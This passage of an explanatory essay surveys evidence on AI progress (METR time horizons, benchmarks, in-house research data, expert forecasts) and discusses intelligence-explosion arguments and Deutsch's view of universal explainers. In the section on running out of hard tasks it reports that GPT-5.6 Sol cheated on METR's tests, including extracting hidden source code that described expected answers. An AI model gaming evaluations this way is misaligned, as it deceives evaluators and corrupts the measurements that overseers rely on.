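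Progress may have accelerated further inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can't check the figure, because it includes unreleased models and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report. Naam attributes part of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

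Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to every calculation of this kind. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability scale is always the same amount of improvement. A steady slope on Epoch's index is partly a result of how Epoch built the scale. The same is true of time horizons, since the step from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be much easier or harder than the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Lewis's objection doesn't affect the ranking of models, but it weakens any argument that predicts a date for human-level AI by extending a straight line.

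### Running out of hard tasks

METR's trend has also become harder to extend because the best models can do most of its test tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

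The uncertainty was large even below that level. Lee notes that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". A chart that shows only the central estimates makes recent progress look much better established than it is.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such attempts. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the figures reliable.

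These problems aren't evidence of slower progress, although sceptics sometimes present them that way. A model that solves almost every task could be slightly better than the last one or far better, and the tasks can't show which. METR has responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used them for an update in November. Newsroom America's summary of press coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

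### Succeeding half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticises METR's headline figure. He argues that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI and that a 50 per cent success standard doesn't address it.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In the worked example, where the 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours, the 99 per cent horizon would be a little over a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

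A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at such a task has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, but the user needs some way to check the answers, such as a program, to tell which are right.

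METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, models held to a stricter standard will reach a given ability later, but they will still reach it. In the worked example, the 80 per cent horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon, a delay of about nine months if horizons double every four months. Limited reliability is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace someone for two days, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait.

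### Work that isn't programming

METR's tasks are mostly programming tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let a model automate every job, partly because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take. Someone who knows the code well may finish much faster, so a "two-hour task" may be a much smaller piece of a real employee's work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

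The exponential trend also appears outside programming, though the 16-hour figure applies only to programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

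A newer test, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), shows how uneven the models' abilities are. It covered 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, and the best model scored 12 per cent. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance, where it had to find the relevant information among thousands of files. Safety filters lowered some scores. The tasks also came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial reason to find gaps.

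The result is good evidence that the models of November 2026 couldn't do the work of professionals in all these fields without help. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2027, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started near zero and rose steeply within six months.

### What happens in real research

Data from inside AI companies come closer to ordinary work, because employees wanted the tasks done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures, assuming the tasks were about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

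| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but in October it was still a fraction of the 16 hours that METR had measured in the spring. The 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside their range, so those figures may be badly wrong. The mixture of tasks may also have changed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers' choices about what to delegate may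 explain part of the improvement.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. He puts the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, where he allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's pace OpenAI's horizon on real tasks would take about 20 months to reach that benchmark estimate. But Naam finds that it grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the gap was widening.

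Models also did worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Developers find such skills harder to train because no program can check whether the model did well.

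The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a research contest with a definite score, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per attempt to improve an entry that people had already refined through dozens of records. The two best agents made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. People typically spent about $2,500 of work for each 1 per cent, so the agents produced real improvements, but at a higher price. The agents were mid-2026 models, and stronger ones have appeared since.

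### What the forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of human-level AI run from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond, partly because they concern different machines.

The earliest dates come from people who extrapolate progress in programming. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI outperforms the best human programmers in 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Naam reports that by late 2026 the models in the scenario complete tasks that take people months. The group has since revised its forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

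OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of developing an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision and wouldn't have to be good at anything besides AI research. AI companies have a financial interest in appearing close to their goals, but they also see new models months before anyone else.

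The forecasting website Metaculus collects predictions of when two kinds of machine will exist. The weaker one has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, answer questions that depend on common sense, and learn an old video game quickly. The stronger one has to pass a harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs, and assemble a model car from its instructions. On 26 July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker machine and October 2032 for the stronger one. Part of the gap is presumably because assembling the car requires a robot.

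*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference is the kind of framing effect that Kahneman and Tversky studied, and it suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

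In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median participant gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent.

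| Forecast or target | What the machine must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | Outperform the best programmers | 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Do AI research under supervision | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker machine | Pass four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger machine | Pass harder tests and build a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
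| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat strong professionals at all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because agents don't retain what people tell them. His estimate is much earlier than the experts' median of 2050, but he is often counted among the sceptics because it is later than the two or three years that some people expect.

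Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from adding conventional software, such as programs that run and check code, and that the approach works best in fields where such checks exist. If he is right, scores in programming will keep rising without similar gains in law or management. LeCun likewise doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Both objections are reasons not to extrapolate from current methods, but researchers could find better ones, and neither objection implies that this would take decades.

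### The view from outside

Kahneman and Tversky had a general method for predictions like these. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman described a team he led in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. The members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked a colleague who was an expert on curriculums how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on regardless and took eight years.

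The team had used what Kahneman called the inside view, reasoning from its own plans and progress. A forecaster taking the outside view first looks at how similar cases turned out, then adjusts for what is special about the present one. Extrapolating from METR's chart is an inside view of AI because it relies on the details of current progress.

Past predictions of human-level AI are the most obvious comparison for current ones, and their record is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Armstrong and Sotala examined many such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) and found that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

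The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can turn this record into a probability. If something has failed to happen in *n* years, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers founded the field in 1956, so *n* is 70, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. But the rule treats every year alike, although developers now make far more attempts, with far more computing power, than they did in 1970. The record is also less damning than it looks, because until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, even on the day before it arrives.

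Recent forecasts of particular achievements have usually underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Institute said in 2026 that its median expert still appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

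People who study AI full-time have made the same mistake. Researchers who measured how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning predicted a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the model's time horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected to find that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. But if Naam is right, *AI 2027* overestimated what models would do in real work by a factor of more than 100.

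Both records can be good guides because they concern different predictions. Simon and his successors set far too early a date for machines doing all human work, while the recent panels mostly set too late a date for machines passing a particular test. Someone who took both records seriously would expect models to pass the current tests sooner than experts predict, but would expect full human-level AI to take longer than the test results suggest, because the tests leave out some of the work it would have to do.

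As of December 2026, the evidence supports a fairly confident forecast that models will complete many well-defined programming projects lasting weeks within a year or two. The range of plausible dates for a machine that outperforms strong professionals at all desk work is very wide. Both the early 2030s and a date after 2045 are serious possibilities, because performance has risen quickly even on OpenAI's real tasks, but reliability and judgement have improved much less, and nobody has a trustworthy trend for either.

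## Would machines that match humans go on to surpass them?

The best-known reason to expect machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it is that designing machines is intellectual work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. It would therefore be better than people at designing machines, so it could build a still better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that people would never need to invent anything after that first machine.

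### The argument step by step

Good started with a machine far above the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, needed only one slightly above it. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be one more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be one far more intelligent still, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

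Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also assumed that no disaster would stop the process and that nobody would choose to stop it.

He defends the first premise much as Kahneman does, arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to build something that does the same work.

The second premise depends on how people build human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence, but they can't adjust the method to produce something cleverer. Copying a brain in a computer has the same drawback, because making the copy more accurate wouldn't make it cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different, since developers can enlarge the network, train it for longer or improve the training method. Developers have improved language models in all these ways, so the second premise seems fairly likely to be true unless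 people are close to the limit of possible intelligence. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to such a limit.

The second premise is enough for machines to exceed us, even without an intelligence explosion, because human engineers could keep improving them at their usual pace.

### Growing or shrinking gains

The argument depends most on its third premise. This premise relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his reply to commentaries on the article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it.

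Suppose the best human designer scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a machine that scores 110. That machine builds another, and so on. The table shows the scores if each gain is 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times the previous one.

| Machines built | 0.8 times | Equal | 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 134 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 |

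Suppose the human designer scores 100 and the first machine scores 10 points more. If each later gain is 0.8 times the one before, the gains add up to 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50, so no machine ever scores more than 150. The scores grow without limit if each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before. If the proportionality thesis is true and every machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, each gain is 1.1 times the one before, and the 49th machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the human who started the process.

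Chalmers conceded that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat of this kind to his argument. He replied that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person invents nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing worked on a problem that was ready to be solved, and the problems left for later designers may be much harder.

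The argument also needs a meaningful scale of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledged that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. It is therefore more informative to ask about something researchers can count, such as the computing needed to train a model to a given standard.

The pace of improvement also depends on how long each machine takes to design the next. If every design took two years, the 20 machines in the table would take 40 years. But if each machine also ran twice as fast as its designer, the design times would be 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which add up to less than 4 years however many machines there are. Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop this acceleration long before it reached infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each cycle takes as a neglected but pivotal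 factor. It finds that runaway growth towards infinity is harder than recent economic models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

### Copies, shared learning and hardware

Machines could also pass the human level without a better design. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 18 others. It says only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI, and copies of an AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. According to 董静 (Dong Jing), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper estimates that one leading company already has enough computing power for this, if such an AI cost about as much to run as today's best models.

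Making many copies of a machine that matches humans would create what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. The copies would be more useful if they shared what they learned. A professor needs years to pass on a skill, but a developer who improves a model can update every copy at once. Each copy might then know more fields than any person has time to study, though a person who lived long enough could learn them too.

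Faster chips make the same mind quicker, and extra chips allow more copies of it or longer thought. Developers can also use extra chips to train a larger network, which may be able to do things the smaller one couldn't do in any amount of time. Of these, only training a larger network leads directly to a mind of higher quality, although a million quick copies might discover a better design.

Adding researchers helps less when work has to happen in order. If a project needs 30 experiments that each take a week and depend on the one before, it will take 30 weeks no matter how many researchers work on it. Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report, listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits of this kind could delay runaway growth even after machines do all the research.

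### What AI companies report about themselves

Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads, completing the work with only high-level supervision. GovAI reports that this estimated share was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the estimate.

How much faster a project goes when AI does part of it depends on how long the rest takes. If Claude did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 74 per cent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a growing role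 for AI in research doesn't by itself show a sustained process in which each improvement helps to produce the next.

Other company figures have risen too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. It also cites Anthropic's report that the amount of code its engineers merged per day had grown roughly eightfold since 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

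OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Simon Willison (2026) discussed on his blog shows a typical researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures show that OpenAI thinks the help is worth paying for, but they don't measure how much it has sped up research.

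### Research that no program can score

Outsiders have run a more direct test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so the agents could use the web but couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and more money for running experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

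The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money for model calls unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults in advance, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

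The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It also mainly tested Claude Opus 4.8, which other models have since surpassed. However, when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one project using OpenAI's own software, nearly all the same failures occurred. The study is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could carry out research but not direct it well. This is compatible with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because much of an AI company's work consists of well-defined tasks.

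Agents also showed their limits in METR's contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where the best gained only 1 to 1.5 per cent. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, according to The Decoder, an average of about 4.4 per cent per step, though most of those steps came when the training was less refined. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. If new models can't find harder ones, their contribution will soon run out.

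### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure something very close to the ratio in the table. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. *c* is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They set it at 6.5, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index. *e*, how much one more point of capability adds to research effort, is unknown. The product of the three exceeds 1 if *e* is more than about 15 per cent.

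The rough estimate of *e* comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

With *e* at 9 per cent, the product is about 0.6. Each gain would then be about 0.6 times the last, so a first gain of one point would lead to about 2.4 points in all. On these numbers, AI is already speeding up its own development, but not enough to keep accelerating by itself.

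The estimate of *e* is probably too high for the period it covers. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a real fourfold gain in people's productivity would raise total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computing. But 9 per cent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

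The other numbers are uncertain too. 董 reports that the paper by Hinton and colleagues puts the return to research at about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. This appears to be the same quantity as *r*. If so, the threshold for *e* falls to between 8 and 13 per cent, and the estimate of 9 per cent could be above or below it. But if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure might suggest, *r* could be below 1 and the threshold higher. The calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration look less likely at present, but it can't rule one out.

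Hinton and colleagues calculate that if machines did all AI research and the returns held up, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are evidence that machines can't yet do all AI research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Hinton and colleagues say limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion. They signed the paper in a personal capacity, but much of their evidence about automation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, where two of them hold senior posts.

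### Computing, experiments and data

The strongest reason to expect the returns to fall is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. A million AI researchers with the same chips would have a million times as many ideas to test but no more computing power to test them. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, but nobody knows how far skill can replace computing power, and a study that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

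More computing may also be necessary before better algorithms pay off. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 100, *C* is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until *T* rises too. There is evidence that past improvements did work best at large scale, but that may be because developers expected more computing and looked for methods that would use it. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for different ones.

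A process can also stall because AI speeds up only part of it. Suppose training uses half its computing on each of two stages, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. Training becomes twice as efficient, then improves no further until someone finds a better method for the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind.

Data could impose a similar limit, since much apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in choosing and producing training data. Models can help produce more data, especially where a program can check the answers. It is harder to see how a model could produce reliable examples of good management without evidence of what happens to real companies.

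Money can relieve some of these shortages. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for chips and data, so the feedback can continue through the wider economy. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. But building data centres is much slower than copying software, and at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be people or machines choosing not to continue.

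### Faster progress at what?

An explosion in one ability may not spread to others. Chalmers showed that his argument for an intelligence explosion works without a general measure of intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as doing science. He expected enough of these links to make an explosion interesting, but thought it was an open question how strong they were.

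Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It is easy to check whether code runs faster or training has become cheaper, so AI might become far better than people at both kinds of work and use those skills to improve itself further. The same machines might gain little in work where feedback is slow or ambiguous. While pursuing a narrow goal, they could still discover a more general way of learning, such as one that lets a model learn permanently from a few examples. Without such a discovery, years of progress in programming and mathematics could happen in months while AI's ability to run a company or bring up a child improved no faster than before.

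## Could a machine have thoughts no human could follow?

Even if machines improve themselves far beyond our level, people may be able to learn their ideas once someone explains them. Very few people could have invented calculus, but millions have learned it. A machine would surpass us more thoroughly if we couldn't understand some of its ideas however patiently anyone explained them, just as a chimpanzee can't understand calculus. The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks such ideas may exist, but the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks they can't.

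### What a chimpanzee can't learn

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes Rees as writing that, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, some aspects of reality may be "beyond the capacity of our brains". More time wouldn't help the chimpanzee, just as it wouldn't help Vinge's dog, because the chimpanzee can't learn the language or algebra needed to express the theory.

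Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Our brains are about three times as large as theirs but are organised in much the same way. Bostrom argues that fairly small changes in brain design gave humans abilities no other animal has, and that these abilities depend on specialised circuits as well as processing power. If so, engineers might find another small change with an equally large effect.

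Human brains also have limits. Most people can keep only about four unrelated things in mind at once. They get round this by grouping, so the 12 letters FBICIABBCNHS become four familiar names. But grouping works only when the pieces belong together. Suppose an explanation depended on how 40 things interacted, and every combination had a different effect. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a person who considered one a second would need about 35,000 years. A mind that could take in all 40 things at once might find the explanation obvious.

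The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one such jump has happened, but not that another is possible. Human history also gives some reason to think that understanding depends on more than brain design. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours and knew no physics, yet a baby from that time would presumably learn it if she grew up today. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch said that humans and their extinct relatives had been creative for at least hundreds of thousands of years before they made rapid progress. He thinks creativity evolved to help people work out what others were doing and why, and that they very rarely used it to improve anything. On this view, knowledge and culture greatly expanded what people can understand, with hardly any change to the brain.

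### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's case against Rees has four steps:

1. Given enough time and memory, a brain can carry out any computation that any other machine can.
2. The brain's hardware therefore limits people only in speed and memory, and they can add more of both.
3. People can create explanations, and no explanation is permanently out of their reach.
4. Other minds can therefore differ from ours only in speed, memory and what they know.

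The first step is the point Hassabis made against LeCun. Deutsch accepts it because a person can imitate a universal Turing machine by doing mental arithmetic, so the brain must be at least as powerful as one. He told Sana that the brain can't be more powerful, because no model of computation is. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, he concluded from the same theory that AGI must be possible, much as Kahneman did from the idea that the brain is a computer.

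Deutsch explained the second step in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He also responded to the idea that aliens might have special hardware for concepts we lack. Suppose one part of the brain produced love, and someone were born without that part. It would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that worked out which signals to send could replace it, and the person could then feel love. Deutsch thinks engineers could supply any other missing part in the same way.

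The third step is about software. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can explain anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a machine that thinks in the full sense will also be a universal explainer. He told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that AGI is the most a computer program could be.

### One word in 31,700 years

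The first step is sound if we ignore limits of time and memory, but we can infer very little about understanding from it. To produce one piece of text, such as a short word, a language model does roughly two arithmetical operations for each adjustable number it uses, so a model that uses 500 billion of them does about a trillion operations. A person could do the same sums with a pencil, but at one a second, without sleep, they would need about 31,700 years.

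Suppose the word belonged to an answer about quantum physics, in a language the person couldn't read. They would have carried out the computation perfectly without learning any physics or even knowing what the word meant. Even if they continued for a few million years and produced a whole paragraph, they still wouldn't understand it.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a similar case, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Many philosophers replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. If they are right, the pencil sums might also produce understanding, but that understanding wouldn't belong to the person holding the pencil, who would be doing the job of a computer chip.

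One of Deutsch's own examples leads to the same conclusion. In his interview with Patel, he guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. Apes have much less memory than people, but people use only a little of theirs at a time. An ape's brain may therefore be good enough to run a mind that understands quantum theory. In Deutsch's view, no ape understands any of it because apes lack the necessary program.

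Deutsch distinguishes between running a program and understanding. He told Walker that the main thing a universal machine lacks is knowledge, and he told Sana that nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI would be. The universality of computers therefore can't establish that people can understand everything, so that claim has to rest on the third step of the argument.

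Deutsch also gave Sana a good example of following something without grasping it. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list. Finding one entry among a million takes an ordinary computer about 500,000 checks on average, but Grover's algorithm needs only about 800 steps. Deutsch can work through it line by line and prove that it works, but he said he has no intuition of why it does. Other physicists find it natural to picture the method as a series of small rotations, so his difficulty isn't evidence that the reason is beyond humans. It does show that even an expert can check every step of a proof and still lack the understanding he wants.

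### Is explaining all or nothing?

The Deep Dish's *book review the beginning of infinity* summarises the third step as the claim that a mind either can create explanations or can't, and that if it can, there are no limits to what it can explain. Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* compares this with ways of writing numbers. Ordinary Roman numerals run out at 3,999 unless someone invents new symbols, whereas the ten digits we use now are enough to write any whole number. A small change in the rules removed the limit, and Deutsch thinks something similar happened when people became able to explain things.

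The comparison also shows how the argument can go wrong. A system that can write every whole number, of which there are infinitely many, may still be unable to write a fraction. In the same way, people might go on producing new explanations for ever, and there could still be some they never reach. To rule this out, Deutsch needs to show that people can reach every explanation, as well as that they will never run out of new ones.

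Deutsch came closest to doing so in his conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker hosted. In 1900, nobody would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would matter for generating electricity. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch concluded that any mind confined to a fixed set of ideas will eventually meet a problem it can't solve, because nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will require. This is a good reason not to confine a machine's thinking, but people could be in the same position. If there were something that human minds couldn't think of, we would also meet problems we couldn't solve, and we might mistake them for merely difficult ones.

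Pinker doubted that general intelligence was a coherent idea, for reasons much like Kelly's and LeCun's. But being bad at something doesn't mean you can never learn it.

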